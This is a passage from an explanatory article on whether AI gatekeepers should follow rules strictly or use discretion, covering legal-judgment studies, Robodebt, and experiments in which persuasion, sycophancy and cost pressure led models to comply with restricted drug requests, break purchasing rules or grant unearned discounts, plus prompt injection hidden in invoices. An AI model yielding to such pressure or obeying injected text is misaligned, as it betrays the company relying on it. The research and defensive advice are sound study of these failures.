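Other errors come from reading the contract. The model answers each question from the clauses that the software retrieves. If the software doesn't retrieve the clause that requires documents to be marked, the model may answer that the contract has no such requirement, and the formula will then flag a contract that complies.

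A mistake in a formula affects every contract, just as a hotel limit mistyped as 2,000 affects every employee. But a lawyer can read the formula, find the mistake and correct it once, without changing how the system applies the other 94 guidelines.

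## Is strict rule-following better than human discretion?

The contract formula gives a stable verdict partly because only five facts can affect it. The fixed check on the $200 hotel cap uses only the price, so it refuses the stranded traveller every time. Whether a company should want this depends on how often its rule gives the wrong answer and how well a person would recognise those cases.

Legal researchers have studied a version of this question by giving judges and language models the same cases. In their terms, a formalist judge decides by the legal rules alone, while a realist judge also responds to fairness, sympathy or other considerations.

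### A war-crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international war-crimes tribunal. The judges received different versions of the case. An earlier ruling (a precedent) supported the lower court's decision in some versions and weighed against it in others. The researchers also used legally irrelevant details to make the defendant more sympathetic in some versions.

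Spamann and Klöhn detected no effect of the precedent, but the rates at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Law professors surveyed had expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant's characteristics. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's characteristics.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o and compared its decisions with those of the judges (31 by their count). The precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, which was the opposite of the pattern among the judges. Law students had behaved much like GPT-4o in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried several ways of instructing the model to decide more like a judge, but none worked.

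The experiment doesn't clearly show who decided better. Spamann and Klöhn describe their precedent as weak, so a judge who gave it little weight may have been applying the law correctly. The effect of sympathy is harder to defend. A clerk can justify paying the $260 hotel bill because of the storm, which bears on whether the expense was reasonable, but paying it because he likes the traveller is favouritism, and that is closer to what the experiment tested.

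The human results are also imprecise, because with only about 16 judges for each defendant, chance alone could easily move the difference between the two groups by 30 percentage points in either direction. The precedent may have had a moderate effect that the experiment was too small to detect.

Posner has suggested that a model would behave like a student because it learns the "official story" of law from written opinions, without access to the motives behind them. He made this argument in an April 2026 lecture, summarised in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* The judges' silence about the defendant fits this explanation, since a model trained on their opinions would learn that precedent matters but not that sympathy had played a part. But nobody has tested the explanation directly, and Posner warned that a model's stated reasons, like a judge's,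 may not be what produced its decision.

### Which state's law applies?

In the second comparison, from *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2024) gave 61 federal judges a case about an ordinary car accident. Two people from the same state had collided in another state, and a court in a third state had to decide which state's law governed the claim for damages.

Half of the design depended on where the court sat. Wyoming follows a rule, under which the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota follows a standard, under which the court applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both parties lived. The researchers also switched the two states around and varied which party was more sympathetic, which made eight versions. The answers they counted as correct were:

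| Court | Accident in Kansas, parties from Nebraska | Accident in Nebraska, parties from Kansas |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas law | Nebraska law |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska law | Kansas law |

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with GPT-5. According to Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, the model gave the correct answer 100% of the time and the judges 52%. Neither favoured the more sympathetic party. The large effect of sympathy in the war-crimes case didn't recur with nearly twice as many judges, so it may not hold for judges in general.

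The table shows that a judge who always applied the law of the place of the accident would be right in every Wyoming case and wrong in every South Dakota case. That judge would get about half the answers right without guessing, which is close to the 52% score. Some judges seem to have done this. Spamann and Klerman (2023), summarizing their experiment in *Law Matters Less Than We Thought*, report that judges who were supposed to apply the South Dakota standard tended to follow the place-of-accident rule instead.

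Other judges may have cared most about the compensation. In a 2021 version of the paper, Klerman and Spamann noted that many judges awarded it in full even where the law seemed to require a cap. If only one of the two states had a cap, a judge who always awarded full compensation would also score 50%. That judge would break the law half the time, but on the debatable principle that an injured person should get back everything they lost.

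*OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, a French account of Posner and Saran's paper, adds that every judge followed the law in two of the eight versions, both in Wyoming. It also describes a design flaw that Klerman and Spamann acknowledge. The rule always favours the place of the accident, while the standard always favours the parties' home state. If judges follow the law more often in Wyoming, they may be responding to the clarity of a rule or simply like the answer it gives.

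Posner and Saran point out that some of the judges' departures from the law could be legitimate discretion. Under the South Dakota standard, a judge has to decide which state has the closer connection, and could honestly choose the one where the cars collided. This defence is weaker in Wyoming, where one fact settles the matter, but even there Spamann and Klerman found decisions less predictable than they had expected. The results don't show whether a judge made a deliberate exception, misread the materials or ran out of time.

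The judges and GPT-5 answered the same legal question under different conditions. Klerman and Spamann gave the judges realistic materials and 50 minutes, which is long for an experiment, but a federal judge in court can take longer and normally has law clerks to research such a point. A version of the judges' study had been public since 2021, so GPT-5's training data may have included the experiment and the answers treated as correct, which could have helped the model.

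The 100% also comes from eight versions of one dispute, so it shows that GPT-5 could reliably answer this question but doesn't measure its error rate in legal work generally. The judges' figure is uncertain because the sample was small. With 32 correct answers out of 61, the 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) would be about 40% to 64%.

Computertrends reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%, o4-mini 79% and Llama 4 Maverick 75%. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout scored 50%, about the same as the judges. GPT-4.1 more likely failed to work out which law applied, or used the same approach in both courts, than showed a judge's wisdom about exceptions. A low score can come from discretion or incompetence, and the experiment can't separate the two in people or in models.

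Posner doubts that the models' perfect scores qualify them to be judges. In his lecture, he said that law students also apply the law rigidly, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" His objection depends on experienced judges departing from the law because they have learned when they should. The two experiments don't test this, because neither has an independent measure of which outcome was best.

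### Law or justice, but not a balance

A policy can require both rule-following and judgment, as the travel policy does by setting a cap and also requiring every expense to be reasonable. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, studied how models handle this tension. Their six experiments, comprising about 50,000 decisions on short written cases, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges.

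The people weighed the legal rule against the justice of the case, but the models did not. When instructed to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their stated reasons. When instructed to decide by justice, they disregarded the legal rules.

Katz and Zamir tried to make the models more flexible. Asking for reasons and supplying precedents had little effect on the models, though both affected people. Telling the models to consider how sympathetic the parties were helped somewhat, as did asking them to predict what a judge would decide instead of deciding the case themselves. Even then, the models remained far more rigid than people.

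For a company, one sentence in the instructions could therefore matter more than the facts of a claim. If the company tells a model of this kind to enforce the travel policy, the model may refuse the stranded traveller about as reliably as the fixed check does. If the company tells it to do what is fair, the cap may stop having any effect, and ordinary travellers with a good story could get $260 rooms too. The company probably wants the model to apply the cap in almost every case but make an exception when a flight is cancelled, and the models in the study didn't strike that kind of balance by themselves. Writing the exception into the policy could bring the model closer to it, but that only works for exceptions somebody has thought of.

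Newer models may do better. All three models in the study date from 2024 or 2025, and Katz and Zamir present their method partly as a way to evaluate later models. GPT-5's perfect score in the car accident experiment gives no sign that models are becoming less formalist, but GPT-5 was asked for the law there and so had no reason to look beyond it.

The models also showed far less noise than the people. Katz and Zamir regard this consistency as generally a virtue, but they also discuss its shortcomings. A single model that misreads the policy will apply the same misreading to every claimant, whereas ten clerks would differ enough in how they applied it that some claimants would escape it. Rizner's contract experiment showed that the consistent answer may also depend on which model the company bought.

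### Would people accept a perfectly consistent judge?

A decision can be consistent and still seem illegitimate to the people it affects. Zhang and Xu (2025), in *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making*, argue that consistency helps with technical tasks, such as reviewing documents, where the rules are clear and someone can verify the result. When decisions depend on values, they think consistency gives people a reason to reject AI, because people expect a judge to respond to the particulars of their case.

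The paper supports the argument with surveys by other researchers. In one, 79% of US lawyers used AI tools, but in another, 96% of respondents thought that letting AI represent clients in court "goes too far". Only 9% of US judges thought courts should use language models. About 70% of the public supported AI in an assisting role, while 2% had high trust in it for key decisions.

These figures show that people are more willing to let AI help with legal work than to let it decide, but not that consistency is the reason. The surveys asked different groups different questions, and people may distrust AI judges because the systems invent citations, because nobody can hold them responsible, or because they are new. To test Zhang and Xu's explanation, researchers could describe two AI judges that differ only in how uniformly they rule and ask people which they would accept.

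Another objection would apply even to an AI judge that everybody trusted. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues that a person or a computer can produce words that look like a legal ruling, but that a legitimate act of interpretation requires something more, and that supporters of AI judges have no plausible account of what that is. Posner said something similar about very close cases, where he would rather have a person flip the coin "so we can argue about it".

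This objection is weaker for a hotel bill, because a court exercises public authority over people who never agreed to its procedures, while an accounts office applies a private policy. Posner expects AI to spread first in private disputes, and the American Arbitration Association already has an AI-driven platform for them. An employee may care more about whether she can get someone to look at her claim again than about who decides it.

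### When is an exception the better decision?

An old argument for discretion is that whoever writes a rule can't foresee every case. Aristotle made it in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he described equity as correcting the law when it fails because it is too general. Whoever set the $200 cap was probably thinking of employees who would choose an expensive hotel, and hadn't considered one who could find only one available room.

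Exceptions can also show that a rule is bad, just as disagreements between clerks can show a gap in a policy. A check that never allows exceptions leaves a less useful record, because some travellers will pay the difference themselves without complaining.

Discretion can be unfair, because people who are confident, well connected or similar to the decision-maker may be more likely to ask for an exception and to receive it, like the favoured applicants in Lipsky's account of public housing in Boston. Discretion is also hard to plan around. The stranded traveller needs to know at midnight whether her company will pay for the room, and with a rule she would know, even if she disliked the answer. Kieffaber (2025) argues more broadly that law should put predictability ahead of judicial discretion.

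Simple arithmetic shows when each side is right. Let q be the share of cases in which the rule gives the wrong answer. Let h be the share of those cases that a reviewer recognises and corrects, and f the share of all other cases in which the reviewer wrongly makes an exception. Strictly following the rule produces errors in a share q of cases. The reviewer's share is

q(1 − h) + (1 − q)f

so discretion produces fewer errors when qh is greater than (1 − q)f.

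Suppose the hotel cap is wrong in 2% of claims, and a clerk recognises 90% of those. The clerk does better than the cap only if they wrongly grant exceptions in fewer than about 1.8% of the remaining claims. That limit is hard to meet because ordinary claims far outnumber real emergencies. If refusing a deserving traveller is five times as bad as paying an undeserving one, the limit rises to about 9%. A clerk who is very good at spotting emergencies can therefore still do worse than the cap by being a little too generous with ordinary claims.

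For most policies, nobody knows these numbers. Two well-known studies estimated something close to them in settings where researchers could measure how decisions turned out.

### Bail decisions

After an arrest in the United States, a judge often decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. New York law required judges to base this decision on the risk that the defendant wouldn't return to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used hundreds of thousands of New York City cases to train a statistical model to predict that risk from facts such as the charge and the defendant's record.

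"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" estimates that following a model's ranking of defendants by risk could cut missed court appearances by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without more missed appearances. Judges had released about half of the defendants the model ranked in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

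A serious difficulty with these estimates is that nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. Judges may have noticed something that isn't in the data, such as a defendant's behaviour in the courtroom, and used it to jail the people who would have fled. A model trained on released defendants with similar records would then underestimate the risk of releasing the jailed ones.

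Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this partly by comparing lenient and strict judges, who received similar mixes of cases because assignment was close to random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 70. The researchers can let the model pick the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 80 to jail, then compare the remaining 70 with the strict judge's 70. The outcomes of both groups are known because all of these defendants were released. The model chose the additional defendants to jail better than the strict judges did. But the comparison can only test decisions to jail more people, so the estimate that the city could jail 41.9% fewer depends more heavily on assumptions about defendants whom judges never released.

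The researchers also trained a second model to predict what the judges would usually do with a given defendant. Following its predictions gave better results than the judges' actual decisions, which suggests that when judges departed from their usual practice, they were mostly adding noise rather than using valuable private information.

The judges in this study never saw the model's advice, so they weren't overriding it. The study measures success mainly by whether defendants returned to court, so a judge who released a risky defendant because he was the only carer for his children would look mistaken, though many people would support the decision. But Kleinberg and colleagues found that the model could reduce every category of crime they examined, including violent crime, so judges don't seem to have been accepting more missed court dates in order to protect the public.

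### Hiring against the recommendation

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examines hiring by managers who could overrule a test's recommendation. Fifteen companies introduced a computerised test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. Managers saw the rating and then chose whom to hire.

New employees stayed about 15% longer after the test was introduced, which matters in jobs where people leave quickly and replacements need training. But managers who more often hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available had hires who left sooner. If these managers had been recognising good applicants whom the test underrated, their hires should have stayed longer.

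Outcomes for rejected applicants are also missing here, because job tenure can only be measured for people who were hired. The researchers partly got around this by looking at green applicants whom companies passed over at first and hired later. These applicants tended to stay longer than the yellow applicants whom managers had chosen ahead of them. The comparison is imperfect, since passed-over applicants who were still available may differ from those who had found other work.

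A manager might also make an exception for an applicant who would leave sooner but do better work. Hoffman and colleagues found no evidence in their productivity data that the exceptions led to better work. On average, then, the managers' exceptions did more harm than good. Some may still have been right, and a company that banned all exceptions would lose those too.

The two studies are good evidence that experienced people overestimate their ability to spot exceptions, but weaker evidence for enforcing a written rule strictly. The statistical tools in both studies were built to predict a measured outcome, so their accuracy could be checked. Nobody has run such a test on the $200 hotel cap or on a language model that reads the travel policy. A clerk who waives an arbitrary cap has a much better chance of improving the decision than a manager who overrules a well-tested prediction.

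### A wrong rule applied to everyone: Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is an example of strict enforcement of a wrong rule. Officials chose a calculation, and ordinary software, not a language model, applied it in the same way to everyone.

Australian welfare payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office had annual figures. Under Robodebt, the government compared those figures with the income people had reported. When a person didn't explain a mismatch, the software divided the annual income evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt if the average was higher than the person had reported.

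This works for someone with a steady wage but fails badly for someone with irregular work. In a simplified, invented example, a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman with no work for 13 fortnights correctly claims the full benefit, $6,500 in total. She then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming for the other 13 fortnights of the year. Her average income over the year is $1,000 a fortnight, at which the benefit would be $50, or $650 for the 13 fortnights she claimed. The calculation therefore gives her a debt of $5,850 that she doesn't owe.

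Officials had used averaging before, but in far fewer cases and with staff investigating. Automation removed most of the investigative work, and the government went from starting about 20,000 reviews a year to about 20,000 a week. Automation also left people to disprove the debts, sometimes by finding payslips from years earlier.

When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had recovered about A$751 million of it. In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Officials had expected it to save billions, but by the Commission's figures it cost about A$565 million more than it saved. The Commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who took their own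 lives after receiving debt demands.

The software did what its designers intended, so it would have passed tests of both rule-following and consistency. The problem began with a human decision. The Commission found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging didn't fit the legislation, and that officials went ahead anyway.

A caseworker who looked at the woman's employment dates would have seen that she owed nothing, and many caseworkers making separate decisions would not all have made the same mistake. But the scheme continued even after people with discretion caught the error. In 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The government neither appealed these rulings nor applied them to anyone else. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other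 people with the same kind of debt had no way to learn of them, and the software kept producing new debts for another two years.

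## Can an AI gatekeeper be talked into an exception?

A gatekeeper that can make exceptions is less likely to repeat Robodebt's mistake, because it can respond to the circumstances a person describes. But people who don't deserve an exception may also be able to talk it into granting one.

An employee might falsely claim that a storm stranded him, for example, and the company can guard against this by asking for proof that the airline cancelled the flight. He might also offer no relevant facts and just flatter the model, say he is in a hurry or mention that he knows the finance director. Such appeals can change a language model's verdict, while a fixed rule check ignores them.

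### Why persuasion can work on a model

A language model learns to continue human writing. In that writing, people often agree when an expert asks, when someone mentions a deadline, or when they have already agreed to something similar. A model that has learned these patterns may be more likely to agree when a request contains the same cues.

Developers then train the model on human ratings, which tend to favour answers that seem helpful and polite. This can produce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) cites a study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, who found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the actions involved harm or deception.

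Sycophancy is a particular weakness in a gatekeeper because the person writing to the model is often the one whose request it is supposed to check. The company that wants the policy enforced takes part only through its written instructions.

Persuasion may work because models imitate human writing, but nobody has proved it. Lennart Meincke and Dan Shapiro of the Wharton business school, interviewed about their experiments in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026), said that models were more likely to comply with a request if told that a survey of people supported it, but that a survey of AI systems had no effect. A model that imitates human writing would behave this way, since the people in that writing mostly follow other people.

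### The Wharton experiments

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, held 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, asking it to insult the user or explain how to make a restricted drug. Half of the requests used one of seven principles of persuasion described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author, and the other half were similar but used none. Persuasion raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%. When the model had already complied with a request for a milder insult, it complied with the request for the stronger one every time. These results are now mostly of historical interest, because OpenAI and its competitors have since released several generations of models.

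The follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, May 2026), tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, three newer models that reason before they answer. In 126,000 conversations, the researchers asked for help making one of six controlled substances. The models complied 35.3% of the time without persuasion and 51.3% with it.

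| Principle | What the persuasive version used | Compliance without it | Compliance with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A famous expert as the person asking | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | An easier, related request that the model had already answered | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | Praise for the model | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | A favour that had taken more effort | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | A sign that time was running out | 54% | 63% |
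| Social proof | A claim that others often do the same | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | A family tie | 23% | 45% |

Compliance rose for every principle on every model, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. Some individual effects were far larger than the averages. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, reports that Haiku 4.5 complied with requests about one substance 6% of the time when the person asking was a stranger and 66% of the time when the person was supposedly a relative.

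The table doesn't rank the principles, because each had its own comparison request. Some of those requests already contained reassuring context, which is probably why compliance without persuasion ranged from 19% to 57%. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that different wording could also make any of the principles stronger or weaker.

These percentages include partial answers, such as those that named the ingredients but left out quantities and temperatures, so models gave complete instructions less often than the percentages suggest. The researchers also chose substances that the models sometimes helped with and sometimes refused. The experiment therefore shows that persuasion can change a borderline decision, but not how often it would overcome a refusal that was otherwise certain.

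Newer models may be harder to sway, as Knowledge at Wharton infers from the smaller effect in the second study. But that study also dropped the request for an insult, which was easier to get, so newer models may not account for the whole difference. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that newer models tend to comply much less when they detect a tactic. The researchers had to make time pressure less conspicuous to test it. A clumsy attempt at persuasion could therefore leave an applicant worse off than a plain request.

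All three models were among their developers' smaller, cheaper ones, and none of the requests involved a workplace decision. Developers train models specifically to refuse help with illegal drugs, but not to enforce a $200 hotel cap, which is only a sentence in the company's instructions. It might therefore be easier to talk a model into an exception to the cap.

### Asking for more, then less

Larger models can also be persuaded, although the same tactic can have opposite effects on two of them. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested a sales technique in which a person makes a large request, expecting a refusal, and then asks for something smaller. The smaller request was for a critical opinion about a type of institution, such as which one best fitted an accusation, and the larger was for a complete ranking that the model had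 to declare objectively correct.

| Model | Complied when asked directly | Complied after refusing the larger request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% |

Four of the five Anthropic models in the study became more compliant, while Haiku 4.5 became less so. Model size doesn't explain the pattern, since the largest OpenAI and Google models also became less compliant. A company that switches its gatekeeper to a different model may therefore change which tactics work on it.

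The technique made no model significantly more compliant when Jordan tried it on refused requests from public safety tests, and Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 percentage points. Most of these requests asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. An expense verdict is a judgment, like the opinions in the first test, but it also releases money, so it's hard to know which result would apply to it. The first test used only 60 questions, all of the same kind.

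### Warnings about fraudulent investments

Powdthavee found much stronger resistance when users tried to get approval for a bad investment. The experiment had seven models advise on 12 investments in 3,360 conversations. Six of the investments were frauds or close to it, such as a private fund that claimed to earn 40% a year without a single losing month. Three were legitimate but risky, and three were sound. In April 2026, 1,201 American adults took the adviser's role for the same investments. At the first consultation, the shares who endorsed them were:

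| Investment | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 13–14% | 0% |
| Legitimate but risky | 41.1% | 0.5% |
| Sound | 78.3% | 44.1% |

The models were more reluctant about everything, including an ordinary index fund. A gatekeeper model that withheld approval from more than half of sound investments would have a very high false-alarm rate. But the models in the experiment gave almost no warnings about the sound investments, so they often seem to have neither recommended nor criticised them.

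General reluctance doesn't explain the whole difference. If a refusal to endorse counts as a block, the people's sensitivity (d′) is about 1.9. The models' d′ would be about 2.7 even if their true rate of endorsing frauds were 0.2% instead of zero. The 2.7 is a rough estimate because the models answered the same few scenarios many times.

After the first answer, the user pushed back, for example by expressing enthusiasm, claiming to have done research or citing other investors. Averaged over the frauds, GPT-4o mini's warnings weakened by 2.33 points on a five-point scale, Llama 3.3 70B's by 0.79 and GPT-4o's by 0.52. The warnings of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash became slightly stronger. Models endorsed an investment they had previously declined to endorse in only 9 of 3,350 responses.

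The people reported dropping their warnings in roughly 16% to 26% of cases, depending on the type of fraud and how the user had opened the conversation, compared with 0% to 8% for the models. The size of this gap is uncertain, because a model that graded the people's written answers found fewer dropped warnings than they had reported. More than a quarter of their answers at this stage were also too short, off topic or otherwise unusable.

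The participants were lay people, most of whom scored well on a test of financial literacy. Professional advisers might have recognised more of the frauds. The models had no instructions from a company, but such instructions seem to matter. In a follow-up test, an instruction to keep users satisfied weakened the models' warnings by 0.44 points on average, though it never removed them.

A gatekeeper also differs from these advisers because it may have to refuse a request that would benefit the user. The user who wanted the fraudulent investment would have been its victim, so warning them was both helpful and correct. An employee who asks for $260 they aren't entitled to benefits if the model gives in. Training a model to be helpful could therefore strengthen its warnings about fraud but weaken its enforcement of a travel policy.

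### Persuasion at work

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested a rule closer to a company policy. Twelve models acted as purchasing assistants for a company that wanted to save money. They had to recommend a supplier of toner cartridges, and a regulation required the supplier to have an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while an uncertified one charged $2,800 and delivered sooner.

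When the instructions stated the requirement and mentioned no penalty, ten of the models chose a certified supplier every time. Some models complied much less often when the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%, though five models stayed at 100%. The models that complied less seem to have treated the fine as a price worth paying, so a company might want to leave the penalty for a violation out of its gatekeeper's instructions.

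Okamoto and colleagues also report large failures when a manager asked the assistant to put savings first or an employee pressed for an exception. Stronger wording about compliance in the instructions reduced these failures but did not eliminate them. Employees could also pressure an assistant that had broken the rule into following it. In 94% of more than 6,000 violations, the assistant's explanation mentioned the rule it was breaking, so a company could find most violations by reading the explanations.

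The assistants had to save money as well as follow the rule, and such a conflict can lead a model to break the rule even when nobody tries to persuade it. In one scenario in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), the target for labour costs fell in steps until it was below the legal minimum wage. Within a single step, seven of eight models went from full compliance to violations in 90% to 100% of decisions. A gatekeeper whose only task is to enforce the policy should face less of this conflict, unless the company also rewards it for something like quick approvals.

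In Anthropic's Project Vend, people talked an AI system into concessions. In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop at Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message. According to Anthropic's June 2025 account, employees talked it into issuing many discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted. It also gave some goods away, including a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned offering a staff discount in a shop where nearly every customer was staff, the model announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspected that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too willing to agree.

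Anthropic later moved the shop to newer models and added a second AI agent as chief executive, whose approval the shopkeeper needed for financial concessions. According to the company's December 2025 account, discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved the shopkeeper's requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. The chief executive received each customer's case from a shopkeeper that already favored agreeing. Auto mode avoids this kind of advocacy by hiding the agent's explanations from its classifier.

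The customers at Anthropic knew they were dealing with an experiment, and many enjoyed testing it. Anthropic didn't count failed attempts, so the case shows which concessions are possible but not how often an ordinary customer would succeed.

### People and false authority

People also defer to rank. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) cites research in which pressure from a superior made human auditors more willing to approve accounts with a material error, while pressure from peers had no significant effect. An auditor who refuses may fear for their job. A model has nothing to gain or lose, so a superior's opinion can affect it only as information.

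Impersonators exploit this deference. In 2007, investigators for the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration called 102 people at the Internal Revenue Service and pretended to be from its computer help desk. They asked for each person's username and told them to change their password to one the caller suggested, which would have given an outsider a way into the agency's systems. Sixty-one of them (60%) agreed. In similar tests, 71 of 100 had agreed in 2001 and 35 of 100 in 2004.

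Figures on false payment requests usually measure losses rather than the share of employees who were deceived. In 2024, the FBI received 21,442 complaints about business email compromise, in which criminals often pose as an executive or a supplier to get a company to send them money. Reported losses came to about $2.8 billion, but nobody knows how many requests employees refused.

A false claim of approval can also fool an AI gatekeeper. PolicyGuard's agent handled forbidden requests less reliably when simulated customers falsely said they had approval. The tax agency's employees faced a different kind of request, so the two tests don't show whether people or models are easier to fool.

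### Why the results differ

The results of the drug and fraud experiments seem to differ partly because the violations were clearer in the fraud experiment. Meincke and colleagues chose requests the models were already undecided about, while most of the frauds in Powdthavee's experiment had obvious signs, such as impossible returns. A persuasive employee should therefore have a better chance with a vague rule like "reasonable expense" than with a plain ban on first-class flights. But clarity can't be the whole explanation, because pressure didn't weaken warnings significantly more for the subtler frauds than for the blatant ones.

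The choice of model probably matters more. GPT-4o mini, which gave in so often in the first Wharton study, was also the model whose fraud warnings weakened most. Another study of older models, led by Jordan Rodriguez at the University of Arizona and described by Inc. Russia, found similar differences. When users repeated 100 false statements up to 50 times each, ChatGPT 3.5 agreed with 3 of them at first and 18 by the end, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed in 0.08% of its answers. When users argued for the statements instead of repeating them, most models agreed less often, but DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1% to 22.2%. Some of its answers were sarcastic, so the true increase may be smaller.

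The effect of claiming authority is harder to assess. In the fraud experiment, an appeal to authority weakened warnings about as much as the other kinds of pressure. Other experiments suggest that status has some effect of its own. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence chatbots adopt human power dynamics and social biases in conversations* describes an experiment in which a Qwen model changed its position 25% of the time when a low-status speaker made an argument and nearly 31% of the time when a high-status speaker made the same argument. *Belief in Authority* (2026) found that in groups of AI evaluators, a role label alone gave a participant more influence, and that being labeled an expert gave more influence than being labeled a formal superior.

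Unlike flattery, a claim of authority can be a good reason to change the verdict. If the travel policy lets a manager approve a room above $200, a gatekeeper that ignored every mention of a manager would refuse employees who had real approval. But the model can't tell from an employee's message whether the manager agreed. The company could have managers record approvals from their own accounts and let the gatekeeper look them up, much as PolicyGuide checks a customer's eligibility in a database. An employee could still argue that a $260 room was reasonable, but could no longer get it approved by falsely claiming that a manager had agreed.

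## How are AI gatekeepers bypassed without persuasion?

People can get forbidden requests past a gatekeeper without asking for an exception when its check relies on a false assumption. An employee who invents a manager's approval, by contrast, is still asking for an exception. The false assumption may be that the document under review contains only information, that a violation looks like one, that each request can be judged alone, that the gatekeeper has the facts it needs, or that every action passes through it. Instructions hidden in a document are mainly a problem for language models, but the other assumptions can also fail for a clerk or a fixed rule check.

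### Instructions inside the document

Suppose a supplier sends an invoice with a line of white text on a white background, telling any AI system that reads it to treat the invoice as approved. The employee who submits the invoice can't see the line, but the model receives it along with the company's instructions and may act on it. This attack, called prompt injection, imitates an order from the company, whereas flattery or a false excuse gives the model a reason to approve the invoice.

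In an older version of this problem, which security engineers call a confused deputy, an outsider tricks a program into using privileges that the outsider lacks. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy once they find it. But David C calls language models "inherently confusable", because they don't separate instructions from data, and advises developers to limit what a confused model can do. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

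David C suggests assuming that an attacker could directly use every tool the model can use. If a company couldn't tolerate that, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job. He also recommends a rule from two developers that when a model reads something from an outside party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A supplier can't approve its own invoice, so a model that has read the invoice shouldn't be able to approve it either. The model could extract the amount and the order number, and ordinary software could compare them with the company's purchase order before paying.

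Filters that block known phrases are a weak defence, because an attacker can reword a hidden instruction in endless ways. David C tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection rather than reduce it.

Anthropic designed auto mode's classifier to block some actions regardless of any instruction in the conversation. For example, it is meant never to approve sending secrets outside, even if the user seems to have asked for it. A user who does want to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

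### Disguised violations

A forbidden request can look like part of a routine one. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Cyber Security Centre with five foreign partner agencies, describes a company whose AI agent installs security updates and can write to any file. A malicious employee outside the IT team asks the agent to install an update on every device and also clean up the firewall logs. Cleaning up the logs sounds like routine maintenance, but it erases records that investigators would need after an attack.

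The defence is to check what each action does, regardless of how the request describes it, and whether the person asking is allowed to request it. In the example, the agent had permission to delete the logs, but the employee did not. The agencies also recommend isolating agents so that they can't write to logs.

Attackers can also use names to disguise a violation. They publish malicious software tools under names that resemble those of legitimate ones, and the agencies advise keeping a register of trusted components. A company can similarly protect itself from a lookalike supplier by checking the bank account on each invoice against its own supplier records.

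### Violations split into steps

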